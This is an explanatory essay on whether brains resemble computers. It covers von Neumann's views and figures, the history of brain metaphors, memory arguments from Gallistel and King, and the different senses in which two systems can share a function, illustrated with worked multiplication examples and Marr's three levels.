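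In 1945, "memory" was one of several possible names for the part of a computer that holds numbers. Babbage had called it the "store", and Turing used the same word in 1950. Once "memory" became the usual name, it was natural to say that brains and computers both have a memory.

The engineers' vocabulary soon reached people who studied the brain. In *The Brain Computing Machine*, McCulloch (1949) told electrical engineers that they could think of the brain as a digital computer made of ten billion relays called neurons, and explained its disorders by wrong voltages and parasitic oscillations. In another essay, McCulloch wrote that communication engineers and psychiatrists "may forget" the brain's power supply as long as the brain has power, and turned to signals instead. By 1968 the psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin were describing human memory as a set of stores. They compared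 its fixed features to a computer's hardware and built-in programs, and our ways of rehearsing and recalling to programs that a user writes.

Descriptions like these may be useful, and Atkinson and Shiffrin's led to a great many experiments. But they are not evidence that the mind resembles a computer, because psychologists took words such as "store", "encoding" and "retrieval" from computing. A simple way to test whether a likeness depends on shared words is to rename the part. If we call the computer's memory a "number rack", it still keeps a record of past events, and so does the brain. That likeness doesn't depend on the word "memory", but it is modest, since diaries do this too.

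In 1948, von Neumann gave a lecture called *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting in California on the brain and behaviour. He said that regularities in living organisms could help people plan machines, and that people could to some extent use their experience with machines to interpret organisms.

### Von Neumann's letter to Wiener

By November 1946, von Neumann had serious doubts about the neuron model. *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*, by Istrail and Marcus, quotes a letter he wrote that month to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. Von Neumann wrote that after the great contribution of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch, "the situation is rather worse than before".

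His reason was that their results were too general. He thought they had shown that a suitable neural mechanism can do anything we can describe exactly, and even that one mechanism can be universal. Watching what an organism does therefore cannot tell us which mechanism it has, because too many mechanisms could do the same thing. In his view, only work on the cells themselves, under the microscope, could supply the details. For example, several nets would produce the heat illusion, so feeling it doesn't tell us which of them, if any, is in our heads.

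John von Neumann thought the brain was not purely digital. Its spikes are closely involved with hormones and other chemicals that vary smoothly, and nearly every feedback loop runs through both. He estimated that even the digital part had a million times as many units as ENIAC. He compared studying the brain with neurological methods to studying ENIAC with a fire hose. He proposed that he and Norbert Wiener turn to something simpler, such as a virus, and try to locate every part of it.

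In *Brain Wars*, the linguistics blog Language Log quotes a later objection from the period of the perceptron, an early learning machine. It holds that strictly digital models of the brain need either an impossibly large number of elements or a precision of wiring and timing that biological nervous systems don't have. Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, argues that von Neumann never came to believe that brains and computers were much alike, and finds the same reluctance in his last lectures, *The Computer and the Brain*.

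### What a manufactured likeness is worth

Suppose a notation has symbols only for things that are on or off. A neuron and a vacuum tube described in this notation will look alike whether or not they share any further function. The probability of the resemblance is 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who was 20% confident of a shared function should still be 20% confident after seeing the resemblance.

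Some likenesses between brains and computers are real and existed before anyone described the two in the same terms. Neurons fired all-or-none spikes before McCulloch and Pitts wrote about them, and vacuum tubes had two states before anyone compared them with neurons. But many things have two states, including mousetraps and door latches, so this likeness does little to raise the probability that brains and computers are alike in more interesting ways.

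Copying can preserve function. An engineer who copies the curve of a bird's wing gets lift, because the curve provides it. If the designers of computers had found out what neurons do and built parts to do the same, the resulting likeness would be good evidence of a shared function, even though it was deliberate. But von Neumann took from the 1943 paper a way of doing logic with switches. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that cells simplified in a certain way could do logic, without finding by experiment that real neurons do. The EDVAC's circuits therefore show that the simplified cells are useful for building adders, which tells us very little about real cells.

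### The objection that each age uses its latest machine

Some critics point out that people compared the brain to other machines before computers. The philosopher John Searle, in a remark reproduced by the IT History Society, recalls being told as a child that the brain was a telephone switchboard. He adds that the neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington compared it to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and Leibniz to a mill. In The Brew News' *Technology advancement calls for the reexamination of the brain*, Cobb describes finding the same habit in older and older research, with each generation comparing the brain to the most advanced technology of its time. John Daugman, a computer scientist who has written on the history of these metaphors, warns that a metaphor that at first frees people's thinking can later limit it.

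Karl Lashley, a psychologist who spent much of his career searching the brains of rats for the location of memories, objected to comparing brains to computers while the computer was still new. He pointed out that hydraulic theories had given way to telephone theories, and those to theories based on computing machines. He thought that researchers would learn more from the brain itself and from behaviour than from far-fetched physical analogies, and that the similarities came from oversimplifying the problems of behaviour. McCulloch and Pitts had done something close to this in 1943, when they based their model of neurons on five assumptions, two of which they knew to be false.

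Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Mind as Computer*, argue that scientists tend to model their theories on the tools they use. Psychologists who analysed their results with statistics came to think of the mind as a statistician, and something similar happened with the computer. Gigerenzer and Sturm think a new metaphor can open up new questions and new kinds of data, but they also see a bias towards theories that match the way the tool works. If so, the popularity of a computational theory among people who use computers all day is weak evidence for it.

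Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs meant to simulate human problem-solving, rejected the word "metaphor". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report his reply to their article that a program that simulates thought is a psychological theory, as much a theory as the differential equations of physics. If a program predicts which problems people will find hard and what mistakes they will make, we can test it regardless of where Simon got the idea. But the support for such a theory comes from its predictions, not from any resemblance between a brain and the machine that runs the program.

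The habit of comparing the brain to the latest machine explains why people compared it to the computer, but does not show that the comparison is wrong. The failure of earlier comparisons might suggest that this one will probably fail too, but they did not fail completely, as the telegraph shows. Defenders of the computer comparison can also reply that computers differ from earlier machines in an important way. A computer is universal, so with the right program it can calculate what a mill or a telephone exchange would do next. If the brain's behaviour also follows rules that a computer can calculate, then a computer can reproduce that behaviour, which a mill could not.

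This reply succeeds against the simple induction, and it is the best reason for taking the comparison with computers more seriously than the one with catapults. But it supports only one of the four claims, the reproduction claim, because universality concerns what results a machine can produce, not how it is built. Universality is also why von Neumann despaired of learning how the brain works from what it does.

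## The likenesses and differences, one by one

Von Neumann was due to lecture at Yale University on the computer and the brain in the spring of 1956, but he was dying of cancer and could neither give the lectures nor finish writing them, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. Yale published the unfinished manuscript after his death as *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). In it he gave numbers for the likenesses and differences where he could.

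### Von Neumann's figures and recent ones

Most of his numbers concern what he called active organs, the parts that respond to signals by sending signals of their own. In a computer these were vacuum tubes and transistors, and in a brain he took them to be neurons. The table compares his figures with recent ones. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and a bit is one binary digit.

| | Brain, 1958 | Brain, recent | Computer, 1958 | Computer, recent |
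|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts | 10 billion neurons | 61 to 99 billion neurons | 3,000 to 30,000 tubes or transistors | 336 billion transistors |
| Time per action | 0.0001 to 0.01 seconds | about 0.01 seconds | 0.1 to 1 millionths of a second | under a billionth of a second |
| Energy per operation | 15 picojoules | 0.0015 to 2.5 picojoules | 10,000 to 100,000 picojoules (transistor) | 0.02 picojoules to add two numbers, 1,300 to fetch them |
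| Precision | 2 to 3 decimal digits | 4 to 10 distinguishable states per synapse | 10 to 12 decimal digits | from about 16 decimal digits down to 16 distinct values |
| Memory | 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits | about 10¹⁵ bits | 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits | 2.3 × 10¹² bits |

The range for neurons comes from Goriely and rests on only nine brains. The recent computer is a single processor, the Rubin, which NVIDIA makes mainly for running AI programs. The energies for 1958 are von Neumann's figures for power, about a billionth of a watt for a neuron and a tenth of a watt for a transistor, multiplied by the time per action. The current figures for the brain, 15 to 25 watts and an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, come from *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. The estimates of operations span a factor of a thousand partly because nobody has a settled way to count a brain's operations. *The energy challenges of artificial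 superintelligence* warns that expressing them in a computer's units may mismeasure them.

In 1958 a brain had around a million times as many active parts as a computer. One processor now has more transistors than a brain has neurons. If the number of parts were a sign of shared function, computers would have steadily approached the brain's function and by now passed it, merely because manufacturers learned to make smaller transistors.

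Von Neumann's figure for the brain's memory now looks far too high. He supposed that each of 10 billion neurons takes in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that the brain never truly forgets anything. More recent work has measured dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit. According to *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a spine's size can store between 1.9 and 3.4 bits, which comes to between 1 and 1.5 trillion bits in a cubic centimetre of cortex. If the whole brain stored information that densely, it would hold about 10¹⁵ bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of von Neumann's figure. The Rubin's memory holds about as much as two cubic centimetres of cortex.

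Von Neumann's treatment of precision is more instructive because he tried an argument from analogy and saw it fail. Computers need ten or twelve digits of precision because errors grow during a calculation. If each step enlarges earlier errors by 5%, 425 steps enlarge them a billionfold. The nervous system clearly does hard calculations, so by analogy it should need high precision too. But nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, and he estimated that this allows two or three digits at most. He thought the false conclusion was worth working out because it was so implausible.

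Von Neumann inferred that the brain must reach its results in far fewer successive steps than a computer does. The retina, for example, reorganises the whole visual image in three steps. He also concluded that the brain does not use the language of our mathematics. When we do arithmetic, we may be using a secondary language built on top of the brain's own, much as one computer can imitate another.

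Some computers now work reliably at precision as low as the brain's, which von Neumann insisted no computer known at the time could do. The Rubin reaches its top speed, up to 50 million billion operations a second, on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. It mostly runs neural networks, which tolerate this low precision because they add up thousands of rough products and many of the errors cancel. Low precision therefore distinguishes brains from the computers of 1958, which did long chains of exact arithmetic, but not from computers in general.

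### Pulses, electricity and chemistry

Most comparisons of brains with computers are qualitative. For each feature, we can ask whether we would expect it in two systems that did not share a function. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the feature is weak evidence.

Von Neumann began with all-or-none signals, calling the nervous system digital at first sight because we can read a pulse as 1 and its absence as 0. But heart muscle cells also fire all-or-none pulses, and so does a Venus flytrap when an insect touches its hairs. A long, thin fibre leaks current, so a signal fades before it reaches the far end unless it is renewed along the way. Renewing it at full size solves this problem whatever the signal is for. We would therefore expect all-or-none pulses in many living things that share no function with a computer.

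Over short distances, the nervous system often signals without spikes. Light-sensitive cells in the retina and the cells they contact signal by smooth changes in voltage. When neurons do use spikes, the spikes often don't work like digits. If a computer sends the binary number 1000 (eight) and loses the first pulse, the number becomes zero. A nerve that fires 100 times a second changes its message by only 1% if it loses one spike. Von Neumann called this system statistical and thought the brain had given up arithmetical precision in return for reliability.

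Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who wrote a foreword to the 2000 edition of von Neumann's book, concluded that the brain is "a massively parallel analog machine". Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that this overstates the analogue side of his view. The objection is fair, because he thought the nervous system was probably mostly digital, with analogue processes mixed in. In his example, nerve pulses make a muscle contract, which is a continuous change, and sensors in the body then turn the contraction back into pulses.

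Electricity is no better as evidence than all-or-none pulses, since the heart and the flytrap use it too. Calling a nerve impulse electrical is also only one way to describe it. Von Neumann pointed out that the impulse involves chemical changes, and very likely mechanical ones, and that the three kinds of change merge at the scale of molecules.

Besides the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, neurons release substances such as dopamine and serotonin that spread more widely and change the way many cells respond to their inputs. In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons controls the rhythmic movements of the stomach. When physiologists such as Eve Marder bathed it in different modulating chemicals, the same cells with the same wiring produced different rhythms. A modulator changes how the whole cluster responds and doesn't specify a sequence of steps as a stored program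 does, though a defender of the comparison might point out that both let one set of wires do several jobs.

### Where the work happens, and in what order

A von Neumann machine has to move every number from memory to the processor, which now takes far more energy than the arithmetic. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. In the brain, a synapse strengthened by past activity both stores a record of that activity and acts on the next signal to arrive.

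Because of this difference, simulating a brain takes a lot of hardware and power. *AHaH Computing* points out that a von Neumann machine must move data between memory and processor every time a simulated synapse changes. It cites an IBM simulation of 1 billion neurons, on the scale of a cat's cortex, that needed 147,456 processors and about 3 megawatts. The separation of memory and processor is essential to a von Neumann machine, so its absence from the brain is strong evidence against the architecture claim. It is weak evidence against the claim that the brain computes, because the differential analyser also computed without that separation.

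Brains also differ from computers that carry out instructions one at a time, because much of the brain's work must happen at once. If a person recognises a face in half a second, and each step from neuron to neuron takes around ten milliseconds, there is time for about fifty steps in a row. The small program that multiplied three by five took ten steps, so a brain that worked through its instructions one by one could do very little in half a second.

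Von Neumann explained this by size and speed. He estimated that an artificial component used 100 million to a billion times as much space and power as a neuron, but was 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. An efficient brain should therefore use many slow parts at the same time, and an efficient computer should use a few fast parts in succession. He also warned that one arrangement can't always replace the other, because some steps need the results of earlier steps. Since then, transistors have become much smaller than neurons, and engineers have built increasingly parallel computers. The Rubin, for example, has 224 multiprocessors.

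In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues against critics who conclude that the brain is not a computer because it works in parallel. He replies that computers have not been strictly serial for decades, since even early desktop machines had a disk controller working alongside the central processor. He also argues that analogue signals would not rule out the brain being a computer, because many early computers were analogue. He agrees that the brain is not a serial machine with a stored program, and with two colleagues he suggested a field-programmable gate array as a better starting point. This chip has many small blocks that engineers can set up separately, so that one does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. Marcus and his colleagues proposed that the brain might also consist of reusable blocks, not that it literally is such a chip.

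Marcus's answer to the critics succeeds. Universality also supports it, because a single processor can do parallel work by taking the pieces in turn and storing the results, which changes how long the work takes but not the answer. However, answering an objection to a view is not evidence for that view. The more kinds of machine we count as computers, the less we learn about the brain by calling it one. Marcus in effect accepts this when he says the task is to find out what kind of computer the brain is.

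Von Neumann's EDVAC had a central clock to keep its parts in step. No single clock times the brain's spikes, although large groups of neurons do fire in rhythm. That rhythm is weak evidence that brains and computers share a function, because fireflies that can see one another also flash in step. The lack of a central clock proves little either, since engineers have built processors without one.

Stored instructions are different, because we would not expect to find them in two systems unless the systems had something important in common. If researchers found a code in the brain's activity that one part fetched and another executed, it would be strong evidence for the architecture claim, but nobody has found one. DNA is the best example of coded instructions in the body, and von Neumann counted it as a form of memory and as digital. But liver cells have the same DNA as neurons, so DNA does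 not make the brain any more like a computer than the liver is.

Brains and computers differ in whether learning changes their connections. When a von Neumann machine learns something, the contents of its memory change but its wiring does not. Von Neumann mentioned the idea that frequent use of a connection between nerve cells might make it more effective and disuse might weaken it. Biologists have since found a good deal of evidence for this. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* reports that training rats made the synapses on cells of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, more varied in strength, and that blocking this change impaired learning. Neural network programs do learn by adjusting connections, but their designers took the idea from brains, and the computer running the program still stores each connection as a number in its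 memory.

### How much a single neuron does

Comparing neurons with transistors assumes that one neuron does the work of one switch. Von Neumann doubted this. He thought that if it matters which synapses receive pulses, and not only how many, we should count synapses instead of cells, which would multiply the number of active parts by ten to a hundred.

Research on dendrites has strengthened his doubt. A single threshold neuron cannot detect that exactly one of its two inputs is active, which is why the net of McCulloch–Pitts neurons described earlier needed three cells. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendrites that can do this alone. They produce spikes that are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrink as the input grows. Suppose either of two inputs is enough to reach the threshold. One input alone then sets off a large spike in the dendrite, and the cell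 can fire. Both together overshoot the threshold, so the spike is small and the cell stays silent.

To measure how complicated a neuron's input–output function is, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained neural networks to imitate one. They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a cell with branching dendrites at its top and bottom, from the cortex of a rat. The networks had to predict the simulated cell's output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. A good match took five to eight layers of artificial neurons, with about 1,000 units in most of the networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). When the researchers removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore comes from these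 receptors, which make the response to several neighbouring inputs differ from the sum of the responses to each.

This does not show that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. London told Quanta Magazine that it is not obvious how the number of layers relates to complexity, and that a single enormous layer might also work. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay said that the study compares one model with another, since nobody can record every input and output of a real neuron. A large enough network can also approximate almost any smooth rule, including rules that describe the weather, so we would expect a network to be able to imitate a neuron even if the two worked in completely different ways.

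In July 2026 some of the same researchers published a comparison between species. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, had proposed a score for how badly a fixed network imitates a cell. Human cells scored higher than rat cells, mainly because their dendrites are larger and branch differently and their NMDA receptors are denser and respond more steeply. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, announced the result for the Hebrew University as a possible explanation of human cognitive abilities. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition*, the data came from digital models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. The suggested explanation goes well beyond that data.

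Other work from 2026 suggests that neurons may be simpler in practice. Christopher Lynn modeled recorded neural activity from several brain regions and species using only the separate effect of each input, with no assumptions about how inputs combine. This model, which is equivalent to a binary artificial neuron, explained most of the variability. Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) notes the agreement with McCulloch and Pitts. The two findings may be compatible, because a cell that can respond in complicated ways to a wide range of artificial inputs may rarely need to in a working brain. Lynn's result gives McCulloch and Pitts's switch-like neuron of 1943 more support than it has had for some time. But the likeness is only to one component, and we could wire such components into a von Neumann machine or something very different.

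### The argument from memory

Von Neumann thought the brain must have a memory, partly by analogy with computers. Memory had been vital in every computer so far, so he thought its importance was "probably a matter of principle rather than of accident". He admitted that we knew as little about where the brain's memory was as the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm.

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the mathematician Adam King offered a much better argument, based on what an animal's brain has to do rather than on resemblances. They argued that the brain could not do this without a memory like a computer's, one that it can write to, read from and search by address.

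One of their examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs straight home. If researchers pick it up and move it, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from where they found it. So the ant must have kept track of its position. Suppose it walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, which puts it 5 metres from the nest. If it then walks 2 metres west, it has to subtract 2 from its eastward total and leave its northward total unchanged. The totals must last from one leg of the journey to the next in a form the ant's brain can add to.

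A brain could not have a ready-made response for every case, because there are too many cases. With 1,000 possible values for each quantity, a table for adding two quantities needs a million entries, and a table for adding three needs a billion. A short procedure for addition covers them all, if it can access the numbers. Addresses matter when there are many records. Scrub jays hide worms and peanuts in many places. They go back for the worms after a few hours but for the peanuts after five days, when the worms have rotted. A jay seems to need a record of what it hid in each place and when, and a way to find the right record.

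Gallistel and King doubted that changed connections between neurons could store quantities in a way that let the brain recover them. The same synaptic strength might result from one strong experience or several weak ones, so the brain could not work out the original quantities from it. They suggested that neurons might instead store numbers in molecules inside the cell.

Defenders of changeable connections can reply that networks can combine quantities without addresses. In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon reported that a fruit fly's brain works out the direction in which the fly is travelling by adding up waves of activity across rows of cells. Each wave stands for one component of the fly's present motion. The position of its peak gives the component's direction, and the wave's height grows with the speed. Suppose, to simplify, that one wave stands for 3 centimetres a second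 east and another for 4 centimetres a second north. Added cell by cell, they make a wave of height 5 that points about 53 degrees north of east, so the cells get the right answer by summing their inputs. But an ant on its way home must also add up its movements over the whole journey and keep the total.

Networks can also find a stored pattern from a part of it. Take four neurons, each either active (+1) or silent (−1), and store the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 by making the connection between two neurons +1 if they agree in the pattern and −1 if they differ. Now start the network at +1, −1, +1, +1, with the last neuron wrong. Each neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the connection between them, adds the results, and takes the sign of the sum. The last neuron gets −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it switches to −1. The sums for the other three match their current signs, so they don't change.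 The network has recovered the pattern, which was spread over all six connections. In a von Neumann machine, by contrast, an instruction must give the number of the place where the data is stored.

Synapses seem to have enough storage capacity. Measurements of spines give a total of trillions of bits, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* adds that a neuron can store information through where it grows a new synapse. Connecting to one of 1,000 possible partners stores about 10 bits, several times what the size of a spine can hold. But these figures count what an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse. The network has to retrieve the information through its own spikes, and Gallistel and King asked about its ability to do that.

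In a 2014 experiment on ferrets, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues repeatedly stimulated the inputs to single cells in the cerebellum, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right moment, and kept doing so when the researchers blocked the neighbouring inhibitory cells that might have done the timing. The delay therefore seems to have been stored inside the cell, though the experiment did not show what stored it.

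An addressable memory would be much stronger evidence that brains compute than pulses or electricity, because we would rarely expect one in a system that did not compute. Gallistel and King make a good case that animals store quantities and use them later. The waves in the fly's brain show that a brain can add quantities without addresses when it needs the answer at once. But the waves do not explain how a jay that has buried food in many places can find, five days later, its record of what it buried in one of them.

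## What it means for two systems to have the same function

Gallistel and King asked what an animal's brain has to do, and then what kind of mechanism could do it. Anyone who argues this way about brains and computers needs to know when two systems have the same function, which can mean at least five things.

1. Same input–output function: for every input, the two would give the same output.
2. Same algorithm: they work out the output by the same sequence of steps.
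3. Same causal structure: their parts act on one another in the same pattern.
4. Same role: each contributes the same thing to the larger system it belongs to.
5. Same purpose: they exist for the same reason, such as the job their designers had in mind.

Two systems can match in one of these senses but not in another, as a simple task like multiplying 13 by 11 can show.

### Three ways to reach 143

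The four-instruction program described earlier multiplies by repeated addition. If we put 13 in place 20 and 11 in place 21, it adds 11 to a running total, subtracts 1 from the 13, and repeats until the 13 reaches 0. The total goes from 11 to 22 to 33 and so on up to 143. The program carries out 40 instructions, three on each of the 13 passes and then the instruction to stop.

Halving and doubling is an old alternative way to multiply 13 by 11. We halve 13 repeatedly, ignoring remainders, until we reach 1, and double 11 each time. We then add up the numbers from the doubled list that are beside odd numbers, including the 11 beside 13.

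| Halved | Doubled | Odd? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | Yes | 11 |
| 6 | 22 | No | 11 |
| 3 | 44 | Yes | 55 |
| 1 | 88 | Yes | 143 |

The method works because 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, so thirteen elevens are 88 + 44 + 11. The same machine can use the method if it also has instructions for halving a number and checking whether a number is even.

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | If place 20 holds an even number, go to place 3 |
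| 2 | Add the number in place 21 to the number in place 22; leave the sum in 22 |
| 3 | Add the number in place 21 to itself; leave the sum in 21 |
| 4 | Halve the number in place 20, dropping any remainder |
| 5 | If place 20 does not hold 0, go back to place 1 |
| 6 | Stop |

This program reaches 143 in 20 instructions, and its advantage over repeated addition grows as the numbers get larger. It multiplies 1,000 by 11 in 47 instructions, while repeated addition takes 3,001.

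Suppose somebody builds a calculator out of toothed wheels. The operator sets it to 11, sets a counter to 13 and turns a crank. Each turn adds 11 to the wheels that show the total and moves the counter down by one. When the counter reaches 0, a catch locks the crank, and the total reads 143. This calculator also multiplies by repeated addition, although it has no electricity, no stored instructions and no processor.

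### Which senses hold

The two programs and the crank calculator all turn 13 and 11 into 143, but sharing an input–output function requires the same output for every input, and their outputs differ when the multiplier is 0. If place 20 starts at 0, the repeated-addition program adds 11 before it checks anything, takes the 0 down to −1, and never stops. The halving program and the crank calculator correctly give 0. So all three share an input–output function only for multipliers from 1 up to the largest they can all hold. Testing them on ordinary multiplications would not reveal the difference.

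In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller takes a similar example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. When a computer is given 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, it returns the same number, but when given 6, it returns 126. It computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the product is zero for the first five inputs.

Flanagan then imagines that the computer adds 2n − n at the end instead of n. The outputs stay the same, and Flanagan would accept either rule as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the two rules are incompatible accounts of what happens inside the computer, so they can't both be right. In the standard terms he uses, procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also match one to one and occur in the same order.

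Repeated addition and halving are weakly equivalent (apart from the problem with 0) but not strongly equivalent. In multiplying 13 by 11, repeated addition takes the total through thirteen values and halving takes it through only three (11, 55 and 143), so the values cannot be paired one to one.

The repeated-addition program and the crank calculator match more closely. After each pass of the program and each turn of the crank, both systems have the same counter and total, going from 12 and 11 to 11 and 22, and so on down to 0 and 143. Within a pass, though, the program changes the total before the counter, while the crank changes both at once. So they share an algorithm if we compare whole passes, but not if we compare single instructions.

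The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called how finely we divide a process into steps the "level of aggregation". In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), he considers choosing this level one of the hardest problems in explaining thought. If the steps are too coarse, a whole multiplication counts as a single step, and any two systems that get the right answer share an algorithm. If the steps are too fine, hardly any two machines share one.

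Pylyshyn's solution is to describe a process in terms of the system's own basic operations, which he calls its functional architecture. An algorithm runs directly on a machine only if the machine has a basic operation for each of its steps. A machine without a halving instruction has to find half of 13 by some longer procedure, so it can use the halving method only by imitating a machine that has the instruction. We don't know the brain's basic operations. Without independent evidence about them, Pylyshyn says, we cannot call a program strongly equivalent to a human thought process.

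Causal structure concerns how a system's parts act on one another. In the crank calculator, each turn of the crank moves the counter and the total directly. In the computer, both numbers sit in memory and every change to them goes through the same arithmetic part, so the two machines differ in causal structure even though they share an algorithm. Replacing every transistor in the computer with a relay, while keeping the connections the same, would not change its causal structure. It is less clear whether two computers of the same model have the same causal structure when they run different programs. Their wiring is identical, but stored instructions also act on the rest of the machine, so the answer depends on whether we count those instructions.

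A system's role depends on its surroundings. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes how psychologists explain an ability with a flow diagram, in which one function processes information and passes the result to another. Suppose a payroll program multiplies 13 hours by an hourly wage of 11 pounds and passes the result to the part that deducts tax. A game uses an identical routine to count the squares on a 13 by 11 board and passes the result to the part that draws them. The two routines use the same algorithm but have different roles. Replacing the payroll routine with the halving program, or with a clerk, would change the algorithm but not the role.

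A system can keep its purpose after losing its other functions. If a tooth breaks off one of the crank calculator's wheels and the calculator no longer carries properly, it is still a machine for multiplying, which is why we call it broken. Nobody designed animals' organs, so biologists usually take an organ's purpose to be the effect that led natural selection to keep it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

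| Systems compared | Input–output function | Algorithm | Causal structure | Role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated addition and halving on one computer | Same, except at 0 | Different | Same wiring, different stored instructions | Same, if used for the same job | Same |
| Repeated addition on a computer and on the crank calculator | Same, except at 0 | Same, counting whole passes | Different | Same, if used for the same job | Same |
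| One routine in a payroll program and in a game | Same | Same | Same | Different | Same, to multiply |
| The crank calculator before and after it breaks | Different | Different | Nearly the same | Different | Same |

### Marr's three levels

The vision researcher David Marr argued that we don't fully understand a device that processes information until we understand it at three levels. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), he used a supermarket cash register as an example.

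At the highest of David Marr's three levels of analysis, the computational theory, we ask what a device does and why. A cash register adds, and it adds rather than multiplies because of what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These four conditions define addition.

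The middle level covers the algorithm and the representation, which is how the device encodes the things it works on. The lowest level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, on entirely different hardware.

Marr's highest level combines the input–output function with a reason for having it, which brings in role and purpose. Sameness of algorithm belongs to the middle level, and causal structure belongs mostly to the lowest. Pylyshyn and others have proposed similar divisions, which Varma (2014) compares with Marr's in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*.

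Marr gave representation and algorithm a level of their own because the choice of representation affects how easy each algorithm is to carry out. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Thirteen is 1101 in binary. Dropping the last digit halves it, rounding down, and that digit also shows whether the number was odd. Halving and doubling therefore suits a binary machine very well, but it would be laborious in Roman numerals.

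Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so a decision at one leaves many options open at the others. This is clearly true of computers, whose designers work hard to keep the levels separate, but the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that brains divide into levels so neatly.

### Structure and function match many-to-many

One structure can have many functions. The same processor can run a game and then a payroll program with no change to its wiring. Feldman (1986) observes in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that we can learn almost nothing about the information stored in a conventional computer from its wiring diagrams.

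Different structures can also perform the same function. Gears, relays and transistors can all compute the same sum. Marr describes a machine for playing noughts and crosses that two computer scientists, Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman, built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It uses more or less the standard algorithm, which cannot lose. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same idea to argue that different physical states could realise the same mental state.

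This makes it hard to argue from the structure of a von Neumann machine to the function of a brain. Suppose anatomists found that the brain was laid out exactly like a processor. We could infer that the brain could run programs, but we still wouldn't know which of the processor's functions it shared, because the same processor can do a payroll, play a game or predict the weather.

The choice of structure is not completely free, however. The crank calculator cannot run a game, and Marr pointed out that some algorithms suit some materials better than others. The computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates, and engineers had to lay the wires more or less flat. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as cells, because its wires grow individually and in three dimensions. That favours algorithms that do many things at once. So structure can make some algorithms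 more likely than others, especially in a machine built or evolved for a narrow range of tasks.

### What a computer's success tells us about the brain

Turing dismissed the use of electricity in both brains and computers as a superficial similarity, because Babbage's design for a computer did not use it. He did not find the similarity surprising, since fast signalling usually involves electricity. He added that chemistry is at least as important in the nervous system, and that some computers of the time stored data mainly as sound. He recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

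The advice to look for mathematical analogies of function is good, but its value depends on which sense of function we use. If a computer and a brain give the same outputs for the same inputs, they are mathematically analogous in function. But because computers are universal, we can't infer from matching outputs how a machine produced them. A computer could match a crank calculator's outputs by repeated addition, by halving, or by looking up every answer in a huge table.

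When a computer succeeds at a task that people can do, we learn little about how people do it. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers have a 95% chance of getting a computer to do the task if they use the brain's algorithm, and a 90% chance if they use a different one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the computer's success should raise someone's confidence that the algorithms are the same from 20% to about 21%.

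Arithmetic is a clear case because we know both the method taught at school and the one computers use. Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?* that computers routinely do sums quite differently from the way we learned at school, using binary numbers and shifts of digits. To multiply 13 by 11 at school, we would probably multiply 13 by 1 and by 10, then add 13 to 130. Some people know a trick for multiplying by eleven, where they add the two digits of 13 and put the sum, 4, between them. Others just remember the answer. Knowing that a calculator also gets 143 doesn't help us work out which of these methods a person used.

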